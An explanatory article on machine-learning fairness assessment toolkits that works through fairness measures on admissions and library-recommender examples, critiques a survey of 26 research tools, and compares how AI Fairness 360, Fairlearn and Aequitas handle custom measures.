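# Fairness assessment toolkits for machine learning: how much they automate and which kinds of fairness they can express

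## What a fairness assessment involves, with two worked examples

Fairness assessment toolkits are software that checks whether a machine-learning system treats some people, or some things, worse than others. These systems learn from past records to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or an offender will reoffend. When the records reflect old prejudice, or contain few examples of some group, the predictions tend to reproduce the fault. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the research to a few public cases, including COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending in parts of the United States, and an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured male candidates.

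Widely used toolkits such as AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas take a table of a system's decisions and compute how differently the system treats groups. Some also offer mitigation, which changes the data, the training or the decisions to reduce a measured bias. The European Union's AI Act adds a reason to use these toolkits, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, from December 2027 for a listed set of uses. But the Act does not specify how to measure bias, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026). Someone has to choose a definition of fairness before a toolkit can compute anything, and toolkits differ in how much of that choice they leave open.

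### Four steps and the people who take them

d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues (2024), in *How Fair Are We?*, looked at how the common toolkits behave and drew from them a general workflow: define the bias, specify an analysis, implement it, and judge the result. A domain expert contributes knowledge of the field, a legal expert knowledge of whatever regulations apply, and a data scientist knowledge of the measures and how to program them. Take a university that uses a machine-learning system to decide on admissions, and whose staff worry that it disadvantages women. This example comes from the same paper, which introduces a tool called MODNESS, and so does a later one about software libraries. The counts below are hypothetical, chosen to reproduce the two values that the paper reports.

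The person in charge of admissions and the legal expert define the bias. They name a sensitive variable, the attribute on which they suspect unfair treatment (gender), and a positive outcome, the decision whose distribution they want to check (admission). They also name a privileged group that the system may favour (men) and an unprivileged group that it may disfavour (women). Together, these choices form a domain bias model. It is independent of any dataset, and d'Aloisio and colleagues observe that domain and legal experts can write it without a data scientist. Deciding which outcome is positive takes some judgement, because an outcome such as a customer subscribing to a term deposit can benefit the bank but perhaps hurt the customer financially.

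To specify an analysis, the experts add a scope, a measure and a dataset. The scope is a sentence stating what would be fair, for instance that men and women should have the same probability of admission. The data scientist proposes a measure that fits the scope and then, with the domain expert, collects a table of each applicant's gender and the system's decision. One bias definition can support several analyses. If the experts instead decide that admission should depend on school grades alone, the data scientist needs a different measure and a table that also includes grades.

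The data scientist writes a program that reads the table and returns a number. The data scientist then explains which value would mean perfect equality, and the domain and legal experts decide whether the actual value is close enough. Real systems rarely reach the ideal value, so practitioners set a tolerance, the largest deviation they still accept as fair. Falling within or outside that tolerance does not settle the legal question. Grazioso and colleagues explain that under EU law, a statistical disparity may shift the burden of proof to the organisation, but courts decide whether the disadvantage is serious enough and whether a legitimate aim justifies it.

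### Individual and group definitions

Individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment. In the admissions version that Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, give, two applicants with identical grades and test scores should have the same prospects, whatever group they belong to. A common measure is consistency. It compares each applicant's decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection) with the average decision among the k applicants whose records are most similar, and averages the gaps over all N applicants:

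consistency = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decision for applicant i − average decision for i's k nearest neighbours|

A value of 1 means that all applicants were treated the same as their nearest neighbours. To determine which applicants are nearest, someone must decide how many points in an entrance test make up for a weaker school grade. The method does not specify this, and the researchers who formalised individual fairness acknowledged that the similarity measure must come from outside. Barr and colleagues also advise against individual measures where past decisions may be prejudiced, because these measures compare predictions with the applicants' records, not with the true outcomes. None of the 21 recent studies they reviewed used an individual measure, perhaps for such reasons.

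Measures of group fairness compare groups, and most of them derive from three criteria that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set out. The criteria use three quantities: A, the sensitive variable; Y, the true outcome, such as whether an applicant was qualified; and Ŷ, the system's prediction. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

Independence, written Ŷ ⊥ A, requires that the prediction carry no information about the group. The usual measure is statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, under which every pair of groups a and b has the same rate of positive outcomes:

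P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Separation, written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, requires the same thing among people whose true outcome is the same. Its measure is equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

In the example, qualified women would be as likely to get in as qualified men, and unqualified women as likely as unqualified men. Equal opportunity is the weaker version, which requires equal chances only for qualified applicants (y = 1).

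Sufficiency, written Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, requires that a prediction be equally reliable for each group. Predictive parity applies this to positive predictions, so that the share of admitted students who are qualified must be the same for women and men:

P(Y = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = b, Ŷ = 1)

Readers who turn to the paper by d'Aloisio and colleagues should know that it uses the names independence and separation the other way round.

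A system that predicted Y without error would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. But if Y, the university's record of who was "qualified", reflects prejudice, a system can reproduce that prejudice and still meet both criteria. Statistical parity does not use Y, so a system that predicted Y perfectly would generally violate it.

### University admissions

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and the system admits 175 women and 250 men. The admission rates are 0.35 for women and 0.50 for men. The statistical parity difference, which is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's rate, is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15. The system counts as fair under the tolerance of 0.2 that d'Aloisio and colleagues use.

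Dividing the rates instead of subtracting them gives a ratio of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule for hiring in the United States, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still contains the rule. It governs employment, not admissions, but a university that adopted the same threshold would need a rate of at least 0.40 for women, which is 200 admissions, 25 more than the system gives them.

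The two tests can disagree because the difference test allows the same gap whatever the admission rates, while the four-fifths rule allows a gap of only one-fifth of the higher rate. The four-fifths rule is therefore stricter unless the privileged group's rate is 100%. At a very selective university, a system that admitted 20% of the men and no women would have a difference of −0.20, so it would pass the difference test but fail the four-fifths rule.

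The difference and the ratio are easy to confuse. Barr and colleagues paraphrase the US guideline as a limit of 20% on the difference between two groups' probabilities of acceptance. If that means 20 percentage points, the university would pass. The definition of fairness includes the threshold and the choice to subtract or divide, as well as the measure.

The legal threshold may also change. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines containing the rule. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan.

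Fairness measures can also disagree on real admissions data. In a well-known case at Berkeley, which Barr and colleagues recount, 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants were accepted, a difference of about −0.10 and a ratio of 0.78. Within individual programmes, however, men's and women's acceptance rates did not differ significantly; women had more often applied to programmes with low acceptance rates. An analyst who compared rates programme by programme, a variant known as conditional statistical parity, would have found little disparity. The domain and legal experts should decide whether that comparison is appropriate, since it ignores who gets access to which programmes.

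Equal opportunity and equalized odds require one more column, the true outcome. Suppose that 200 of the women and 300 of the men were qualified, and that the 1,000 decisions break down into the following confusion counts, which most group measures are calculated from.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, admitted (true positives, TP) | 160 | 240 |
| Unqualified, admitted (false positives, FP) | 15 | 10 |
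| Qualified, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 285 | 190 |

| Rate | Formula | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcomes (statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / all | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate (with the true positive rate, equalized odds) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
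| Precision (predictive parity) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.91 | 0.96 | −0.05 |

The same 425 admissions violate statistical parity, satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, and miss predictive parity by about five percentage points. The miss follows from the base rates, the shares of each group that are qualified, which are 40% for women and 60% for men. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

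precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If the error rates match but p differs, precision must differ too, unless the system admits no unqualified applicants. More generally, when base rates differ, a yes-or-no predictor can meet at most one of the three criteria exactly, except in special cases such as a predictor that never errs or one whose output is unrelated to the true outcome.

COMPAS, which scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, is a famous example. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as risky almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Grazioso and colleagues note that both claims can be true, because ProPublica compared error rates and the developer compared predictive value.

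These results apply to exact equality. With a tolerance of 0.2 on every difference, the university passes all four rows of the table, though this may be more because the tolerance is generous than because the university is fair.

### A recommender of software libraries

Some recommender systems suggest libraries, which are ready-made packages of code that other people maintain, for programmers to use. These systems tend to favour libraries that many projects already use, even when a newer or more specialised one would suit the task better. Their recommendations then make popular libraries more popular, which leads to those libraries being recommended more often. In a fairness assessment of such a system, the sensitive variable is popularity, the positive outcome is a recommendation, and the unprivileged group consists of unpopular libraries.

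Suppose a catalogue of 1,000 libraries. d'Aloisio and colleagues treat a library as popular if it appears in more projects than 80% of the others do, which gives 200 popular and 800 unpopular libraries. The system recommends the top fifth of its own ranking, so 200 libraries, of which 58 are unpopular and 142 popular. The measure is coverage, in the sense of the share of all recommended items that are unpopular items: 58 / 200 = 0.29. (In research on recommenders the word more often means the share of the whole catalogue that the system recommends, which would be 0.20.)

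How far 0.29 falls short depends on the target, which d'Aloisio and colleagues set at 1. A system with a coverage of 1 would select 25% of the unpopular libraries and none of the popular ones, favouring the unpopular libraries by enough to fail a tolerance of 0.2 on the statistical parity difference. If fairness means equal selection rates, the target is 0.80, the unpopular libraries' share of the catalogue. The system would then recommend 160 of the 800 unpopular libraries and 40 of the 200 popular ones, 20% in each case. The actual selection rates are 58 / 800 = 7.25% for unpopular libraries and 142 / 200 = 71% for popular ones, a difference of about −0.64.

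The system is biased by either target. A tolerance of 0.2 below the ideal value of 1 also sets the lower limit at 0.80, but this is a coincidence that depends on where the line falls between popular and unpopular libraries. If half the libraries in the catalogue were unpopular, equal selection rates would give a coverage of 0.50.

Coverage also does not fully match the scope in the paper, which is that the system should recommend relevant libraries despite low popularity, because coverage does not measure relevance. An equal-opportunity measure would come closer. It would compare how often the system recommends unpopular and popular libraries among those that suit a project. The data scientist would need a record of which libraries were suitable, which is harder to obtain than a count of projects.

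This example involves no protected human group, but a group measure can still be calculated, because it requires only a set of items, an attribute that divides them and an outcome that some of them get. Barr and colleagues quote the international standards body ISO, which defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of "certain objects, people, or groups". The bias still harms people indirectly, such as the programmer who gets a worse suggestion or the author whose new library nobody sees. Popularity is not a legal category like sex or ethnic origin, so the legal expert may have little to add and there is no four-fifths rule to use. The domain expert therefore has to justify the groups, the measure and the threshold alone.

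### What "automation" and "expressiveness" can mean

d'Aloisio and colleagues compare tools by their automation and their expressiveness. Both words are useful, but each covers things that a comparison has to keep apart.

A tool is more automated the more steps it carries out without the user writing code or choosing by hand. At the lowest level, it computes values. The user supplies the decisions and the groups, and a function returns a value such as −0.15. A tool can also generate code. The user describes the analysis, and the tool writes the program that reads the table, sorts libraries into popular and unpopular, computes the measure and compares it with the tolerance. This automates the implementation and the mechanical part of the judgement.

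A tool that sets the fairness measure, the groups or the threshold is making decisions that belong to the domain and legal experts, possibly without anyone noticing. If a tool applied a default tolerance of 0.2 to the university's difference, the admissions office would see the result "fair" and might never learn that a four-fifths test gives the opposite result.

Expressiveness is the range of biases and measures that a user can state. At a minimum, the user fills in parameters: a sensitive column, two groups, a positive outcome and a measure from a menu. If the tool accepts any column as the sensitive one, a user can enter popularity where the designers expected gender and get the statistical parity difference of −0.64. The user can't compute coverage this way unless the menu includes it.

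Users who can program can get around that limit by writing the measure themselves. Coverage takes one line of code, which divides the number of unpopular libraries recommended by the total number of libraries recommended. Das and colleagues point out that the supporting functions in fairness libraries, such as counts of false positives and false negatives, can be used to build a custom metric, which is a measure that the user defines and the tool does not include. In this sense every library in a general programming language is fully expressive, because the user can always add the missing measure. Such tools differ in how much they help with a custom metric, for instance whether they compute it for each group, compare the groups and report it next to the built-in measures.

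Expressiveness can also mean that the user declares the bias in a specification that a non-programmer can read. It might state that popularity is the sensitive variable, recommendation is the positive outcome, and a coverage of at least 0.80 is fair. A domain expert could check this and object to the 0.80, which is much harder to do when the number is in a script. The drawback is that users can state only what the specification language's designers provided for. A general programming language has no such limit, but most domain and legal experts cannot work with it.

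## A survey of 26 research tools scored on six features

d'Aloisio and colleagues developed MODNESS because they thought that existing tools gave users too little room to state their own definitions of fairness. To check, they surveyed tools from software engineering research and scored each one on six features. Few scored well on expressiveness, which is probably right for the tools they looked at. But some scores conflict with the survey's own text or with the original paper on a tool, and the survey left out the best-known toolkits.

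### How the survey chose its tools

In April 2024 d'Aloisio and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for papers published between 2017 and 2023 in 11 conferences and five journals on software engineering. They found 241 with fairness terms in the title or abstract. Of these, 51 also contained terms for machine learning and 56 contained terms for tools. They report that 61 papers remained after removing duplicates from these 107 hits, and they selected 26 of those.

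These numbers do not add up. The survey reports that 15 papers appear in both sets, so removing the duplicates would leave 92 papers. Ending up with 61 would take an overlap of 46. Readers also can't easily retrace the selection. The README of the project's code repository, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *modness* page, lists folders for the software, the baselines and the datasets, but no file of selected and rejected papers.

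The selection criteria are also unclear. The survey excludes papers about improving a model's fairness, yet it includes Fair-SMOTE, MAAT, FairMask and LTDD, which are methods for doing so, and elsewhere lists automated mitigation as a reason for including a paper. A method for repairing training data has little need for user-defined measures, so a low expressiveness score means less for it than for an assessment tool.

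### What the tools do

*Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides fairness testing into generating test inputs and identifying the test oracle, the rule that determines whether an output counts as a failure. A user who wants to specify a new kind of bias needs to change the oracle, but the tools that d'Aloisio and colleagues collected differ mostly in how they generate inputs.

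Themis is one of the simpler test generators. The user names a characteristic, such as gender, and Themis generates inputs, feeds them to the system and records the outputs. It can calculate a group discrimination score, the largest gap between any two groups' rates of positive outcomes. It can also calculate a causal discrimination score, the share of inputs for which changing only the named characteristic changes the output. For the university, Themis would make up an applicant, submit the application once as a woman's and once as a man's, and compare the decisions.

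Nobody can test every possible input. An application form with ten fields and ten possible values in each has ten billion combinations. *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (2017), the paper that introduced Themis, therefore estimates the scores from random samples, within a margin of error. By the standard formula for proportions, about 385 random inputs are enough to estimate a rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however many combinations exist.

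Themis can also look for every set of characteristics on which the system discriminates by more than a given threshold. This takes less computation than testing every set, because adding a characteristic to a set can never lower the score. For example, if the admission rates of women and men are 15 percentage points apart, splitting both groups by age must produce at least one group of women and one group of men that are at least 15 points apart. If gender alone exceeds the threshold, Themis therefore does not need to test gender and age together.

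Random inputs can miss a bias that appears among real applicants. Suppose the university's system ignores gender but favours applicants who took physics, and more men than women took it. Changing an applicant's gender would never change the decision, so the causal score would be zero. The group score would also be close to zero, because randomly generated women would have taken physics about as often as randomly generated men. Themis could find the gap of 0.15 from the admissions example only if the user gave it the real applications or a description of how applicants' characteristics correlate.

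Later generators replace random sampling with a directed search for pairs of people who differ only in the sensitive variable but get different decisions. EIDIG tests neural networks. It searches for such pairs using the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each input. ExpGA and SBFT use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the most promising inputs. ExpGA needs only the model's prediction probabilities, so it also works on systems whose internals the tester can't see. SBFT handles systems that predict a number, such as a salary, rather than a category.

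According to d'Aloisio and colleagues, SBFT found more individual unfairness than Themis. That makes it more useful to a developer who wants examples to fix, but not to an admissions office that wants to know how many applicants the system treats unfairly. A search targeting bad cases will find many even if they are rare among real applicants.

In metamorphic testing, a related technique, the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, or should affect it equally for every group. BiasFinder tests sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, by filling templates with references to different groups. AequeVox tests speech recognition by altering recordings and comparing how much worse the transcripts become for different groups of speakers. Its developers tried it on three commercial systems.

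Astraea generates its test sentences from a grammar, a set of rules for what may fill each position in a sentence. A rule might allow "mother" or "father" in the sentence "My ___ gave a speech", and a sentiment classifier should give both versions the same score. Users can test for a different bias by writing different rules.

Verifiers try to prove that no unfair pair exists. Fairify takes a trained neural network and a fairness requirement written as a logical formula, typically that two people who differ only in the sensitive variable must get the same prediction. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, to search for a pair that breaks the requirement. To keep the problem small enough, Fairify divides the possible inputs into regions and removes the neurons that never activate in a given region. A proof covers every possible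 applicant in a region, including those a test generator would never have tried. But it applies only to the stated requirement, so a network could pass and still admit far fewer women than men.

Most of the mitigation methods change the training data or the model. Fair-SMOTE relabels and rebalances the training data, LTDD removes the biased part of each feature, and MAAT combines a model trained for fairness with one trained for performance. Fairway removes suspect training records and then tunes the model for both accuracy and fairness. Fairea instead measures how much accuracy a mitigation method loses for the fairness it gains.

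Most of the generators after Themis, along with Fairify, use nearly the same oracle, which requires that changing a person's sensitive attribute not change the result. This rule is hard to apply to the software library recommender because a library's popularity comes from how many projects use it. To present the same library as unpopular, the tester would have to alter the usage data the recommender learned from. Coverage is also a property of the whole set of recommendations, so no single pair of inputs can violate it.

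### The six features

d'Aloisio and colleagues report the features in a table with a row for each tool and discuss them in the text. The results are as follows.

| Feature | What the tool must offer | Tools with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or group bias | Assessment of one kind of bias or both | Both kinds: Fair-SMOTE, Fairkit-learn, Astraea, FairML, MANILA |
| Domain bias definition | A way to define biases beyond the usual ones | Astraea in the text; Astraea and FairML in the table |
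| Custom metric | A way for users to define their own measure | Themis, Fairway |
| Metric composition | A way to combine measures | MANILA |
| Automated assessment | Generation of the code for the assessment | All tools in the text; five blank cells in the table |
| Availability | A public package for replicating the work | All except TILE, AITEST and Astraea |

The table has 27 rows, one more than the stated number of papers. It mistakenly lists Themis under group bias only. Themis's causal score compares a person with an altered copy of the same person, which is a test of individual fairness. The survey also compares SBFT with Themis on individual unfairness, which would make no sense if Themis tested only for group bias. With Themis counted correctly, at least six tools cover both kinds of bias.

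FairML, which generates an assessment from a specification, has a tick for domain bias definitions in this table but a cross in a later one. The feature table in an earlier draft of the survey also had a cross, so the tick is probably a mistake.

That leaves Astraea, whose grammar lets users add attributes its developers did not think of. But it works only on systems that process language. A university could use it to test software that reads personal statements, but not a model that takes a table of grades and test scores. Astraea is also one of the three tools for which d'Aloisio and colleagues found no public package.

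The survey describes recommender systems as a domain that existing tools do not cover. But its own selection includes iRec2.0, which recommends workers for crowdsourced tasks and re-ranks its recommendations to reduce popularity bias. The library example involves the same type of bias, but iRec2.0 has the definition built in, so it would not help a user who wanted to assess libraries.

The credit Themis gets for custom metrics is hard to justify. In all three uses its original paper describes, the result depends on either the group score or the causal score. The user chooses the characteristics, the threshold and possibly the inputs, but does not write a measure. If a custom metric has to be one the tool does not include, Themis doesn't qualify. The credit is somewhat easier to justify for Fairway, since a programmer could presumably tune the model for a different fairness measure, but the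 same is true of almost any open-source program.

MANILA can combine several measures, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. Users can't define coverage this way, because it is a ratio of two counts, not an average of existing fairness measures.

The automation scores depend on how the term is defined. d'Aloisio and colleagues define automation as generating the code for an assessment, and they name only FairML and MANILA as doing this. They also write that all the tools offer automatic assessment, which is true only in the weaker sense that the tools run their own built-in tests. The table leaves automation blank for ADF, EIDIG, Parfait-ML, SBFT and iRec2.0. It is hard to see why EIDIG and SBFT would be less automated than ExpGA, which also generates its test cases by searching.

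Availability is also a low bar, because a package can stay public long after its developers stop maintaining it. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 62 fairness projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Only 32% had any code changes within the past year. This sample differs from the survey's, but it suggests that many available tools would need some repair before a university could use them.

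D'Aloisio and colleagues conclude that no existing tool supported custom definitions of fairness or custom metrics, but their table contradicts this. Astraea allows new definitions for one type of system, Fairway might allow a new measure, and MANILA combines existing ones. The table does support a narrower claim, that no tool in the selection lets a user define both a new bias and a new measure for it. These results are from the 2024 preprint of the paper, which *Software and Systems Modeling* published in 2025.

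### The toolkits that the survey left out

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and the Aequitas audit toolkit have no scores, although d'Aloisio and colleagues based their four-step workflow on them. The search covered only 16 conferences and journals, which excluded all three. The AI Fairness 360 paper appeared in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, the Fairlearn paper was a Microsoft technical report, and the Aequitas paper was a preprint.

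The Aequitas listed in the table appears to be a different program from the audit toolkit of the same name. The survey's list of use cases links the name to a 2018 paper on automated fairness testing from ASE, one of the 11 conferences. That program generates tests to search for individual discrimination. The audit toolkit calculates group measures from a table of decisions, and *Aequitas Flow* (2024) extends it with methods for training and comparing fairer models.

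The omissions go well beyond these three. Chen and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on fairness testing alone. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) covers research from CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. d'Aloisio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work from machine-learning venues and say they did not aim for a comprehensive survey.

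This limits what the low expressiveness scores can show. Researchers who publish a test generator at a software engineering conference usually want to show that it finds more failures than the previous one, and a fixed definition of failure makes that comparison easier. The developers of a general-purpose library have more reason to let users add measures. A survey that covers mostly test generators will find little customisation, even if widely used libraries allow plenty of it.

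AI Fairness 360 still affects the results indirectly, because Fairkit-learn builds on it and FairML and MANILA take their measures from it. Similar menus of measures in these three scored tools are therefore not independent evidence that researchers prefer a fixed set.

### The same few datasets

d'Aloisio and colleagues also list the datasets that at least three of the tools used. Several tools appear twice in the same entry. Without these duplicates, the counts are as follows.

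| Dataset | Positive outcome | Sensitive variables | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 a year | Race, gender | 15 |
| German Credit | Credit granted | Gender | 14 |
| COMPAS | No reoffending | Race, gender | 10 |
| Bank Marketing | Customer subscribes to a term deposit | Age | 8 |

Sixteen tools used at least one of Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, and nine used all three. All eight tools that used Bank Marketing also used Adult and German Credit. The true numbers may be higher, because the list omits DICE, another test generator, which was run on ten datasets.

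Some of this repetition arises because the survey chose papers partly for their use of "notable datasets". But the pattern extends beyond software engineering. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reviewed the data that fairness researchers use and found that the same three datasets were the most common. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists 26 papers that use COMPAS, compared with seven that use a dataset on credit card clients.

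Shared datasets probably affect which definitions of fairness tools can express, though neither the tool survey nor the dataset surveys tested this. Each of the four datasets is a table with one row per person, a yes-or-no outcome and one or two columns that researchers already treat as sensitive. Someone who tests a tool on Adult can rely on earlier papers for who might be wronged, by what outcome and on what attribute. The tool needs only a field for the name of the sensitive column and a few standard measures. To show that it performs better than an earlier tool, its developers also have to report the same measures that were used for that tool.

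d'Aloisio and colleagues took their sensitive groups and positive outcomes from earlier literature too, and they note that a normal assessment would not work like this. Their description of COMPAS illustrates the risk. They say that an investigation found bias against non-white women, and in the next sentence they name non-white men as the unprivileged group. A domain expert who had to write the definition from scratch would probably have noticed, but a program will compute a value for either group.

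Narrow definitions of fairness may be as much a cause of the Adult dataset's popularity as a result of it, because researchers who already have a group measure in mind will pick a dataset that suits it. Shared datasets also help researchers compare tools. Without them, nobody could tell whether ExpGA finds more discrimination than Themis or was just tested on a worse model.

The tools for other kinds of data offer some evidence that the datasets matter. AequeVox, BiasFinder, Astraea and iRec2.0 do not appear under any of the four datasets, and all needed a notion of bias that fits speech, text or recommendations. AequeVox, for example, uses a definition of group bias written specifically for speech recognition. But a tool with a new definition does not necessarily let users write their own, and of these four, the survey credits only Astraea with that feature.

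## How AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas handle custom measures

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and the Aequitas audit toolkit, which the survey left out, are Python libraries that work on decisions a system has already made. Programmers can use all three to compute measures that the developers did not include, although Fairlearn provides the most support for this. None of them has a place to record why the user chose a group or a measure.

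| Step | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas audit toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the bias | User marks the favourable label and lists the privileged and unprivileged groups | User supplies one or more columns that divide the rows into groups | User picks the attributes and a reference group for each |
| Specify the analysis | User chooses from a long list of measures | User passes in any function of true and predicted labels | Toolkit offers a set of measures and a decision tree for choosing among them |
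| Implement it | Library computes each measure the user calls | Library applies the function to everyone and to each group, then compares the groups | Toolkit compares every group with the reference group and writes a report |
| Judge the result | User decides, with short texts that describe the number | User decides, with optional confidence intervals | Toolkit marks each result as fair or unfair by a threshold the user can change |

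### AI Fairness 360

IBM released AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, in 2018. It stores data in a BinaryLabelDataset, a table in which every row has a yes-or-no label. The user states which label is favourable and which columns are protected attributes, the library's term for sensitive variables. To assess predictions, the user gives a class called ClassificationMetric two such tables, one with the true outcomes and one with the system's predictions, according to AIF360's documentation. A simpler class, BinaryLabelDatasetMetric, needs only one table, which suits training data or decisions whose true outcomes are unknown.

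The user can put several groups on the privileged or the unprivileged side, but most measures merge the groups on each side. Suppose a university puts 500 women and 20 non-binary applicants on the unprivileged side, and its system admits half of the men, half of the women and two of the non-binary applicants. The admission rate for the unprivileged side is 252 / 520, or 48%, less than two percentage points below the men's. To find the low rate for non-binary applicants, the user has to run the comparison again with them on their own. A few measures, such as some entropy indices, use every combination of protected attributes.

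For the university in the earlier example, `statistical_parity_difference()` returns −0.15 and `disparate_impact()` returns 0.70. AIF360 leaves the user to decide whether either value is acceptable. Its "explainers" put results into words, but the wording can be wrong. In a demonstration notebook on nbviewer, the explainer describes a value of −0.074 as the privileged group's mean minus the unprivileged group's. The documented formula is the reverse, so anyone who relied on the text would wrongly think that the data favoured the unprivileged group.

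A programmer can build a measure that isn't on the list from the library's counts, such as the number of positive predictions. Most counts and rates take an argument called `privileged`, which restricts them to either the privileged or the unprivileged group. If the user leaves it out, they cover everyone. The programmer can also write a new class that extends ClassificationMetric, which itself extends BinaryLabelDatasetMetric in AIF360's source code. OECD's *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* reproduces a description in which the developers invite users to contribute their own metrics and admit that choosing among the existing ones may be confusing.

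### Fairlearn

Microsoft started Fairlearn in May 2018, and the project moved to independent governance in 2021, according to *Fairlearn* (2023), a paper by Weerts and colleagues. The piwheels release list, *fairlearn*, dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* release notes cover compatibility, a bug fix and documentation, and list no new features for defining measures.

Fairlearn does most of its assessment through a class called MetricFrame. The user passes in a function, the true labels, the predictions and one or more sensitive features, which are the columns that define the groups. MetricFrame applies the function to all rows and stores the result as `overall`, then applies it to each group's rows and stores the results as `by_group`. From these it can report the largest difference between groups, the smallest ratio, or the highest or lowest value. Fairlearn's documentation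 requires only that the function's first two arguments be the true and predicted labels and that any others have one value per row.

Suppose the university decides that rejecting a qualified applicant is five times as bad as admitting an unqualified one. It could measure the average cost of the system's mistakes:

cost per applicant = (5 × false negatives + false positives) / all applicants

Fairlearn has no such built-in measure, but a programmer can write the function in a few lines. With the confusion counts from the admissions example, MetricFrame would return (5 × 40 + 15) / 500 = 0.43 for women and (5 × 60 + 10) / 500 = 0.62 for men. Men are worse off by this measure. The system rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both groups, but more of the men are qualified, so more of them are wrongly rejected.

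Fairlearn would report the difference as 0.19, without a sign, so the user has to look at the group values to see which group is worse off. For the admission rates, Fairlearn likewise returns 0.15, while AIF360 returns −0.15.

MetricFrame's other features also work on a user's function. If the user names the degree programme as a "control feature", MetricFrame compares women and men within each programme, as in the Berkeley case. It can also resample the data to estimate how uncertain a result is, as Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* describes, which helps when a group is small. A helper function, described in Fairlearn's *Defining custom fairness metrics*, reduces the group values to a single number that other software can use to tune a model. That number can only be the difference, ratio, minimum or maximum, so a user who wants an average gap weighted by group size has to calculate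 it from `by_group`.

Sensitive features also have to be categories. If the feature were the number of projects that use each software library, MetricFrame would treat every distinct count as a separate group. The data scientist therefore has to write separate code that first divides the libraries into popular and unpopular, and the cut-off appears only in that code.

### The Aequitas audit toolkit

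The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy released the Aequitas audit toolkit in May 2018. As Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, explain, they made it for policymakers as well as data scientists, so it has a web application for people who do not program. The toolkit calculates each measure for each group and divides it by the reference group's value. The result is a disparity, and a group passes if its disparity lies within a range that depends on a parameter τ:

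τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1 / τ

With τ = 0.8, the range is 0.8 to 1.25, a two-sided version of the four-fifths rule. The university's results, with men as the reference group, are as follows.

| Measure | Women | Men | Disparity | Result at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted prevalence (share of applicants admitted) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Unfair |
| False positive rate (share of unqualified applicants admitted) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Fair |
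| False negative rate (share of qualified applicants rejected) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Fair |
| False discovery rate (share of admitted applicants who were unqualified) | 0.086 | 0.040 | 2.14 | Unfair |
| False omission rate (share of rejected applicants who were qualified) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.51 | Unfair |

The false discovery rate is one minus precision. The ratio of women's precision to men's is 0.95, which would pass easily, but the ratio of their false discovery rates is 2.14. When errors are rare, a gap of five percentage points can double the error rate while hardly changing the success rate.

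Before the release, data scientists and policymakers tried Aequitas on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on which ones mattered for their problem. Saleiro and colleagues then worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree, a series of questions about how people will use the predictions. One question is whether the intervention helps or hurts the people selected for it. The user should look at false positives if it hurts them, as a fine does, and at false negatives if it helps them.

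Admission helps people, so this advice leads the university to the false negative rate and the false omission rate. The false negative rate shows no disparity, but the false omission rate shows that rejected men were about twice as likely as rejected women to be qualified. The tree narrows the options to these two measures, but someone still has to choose between them.

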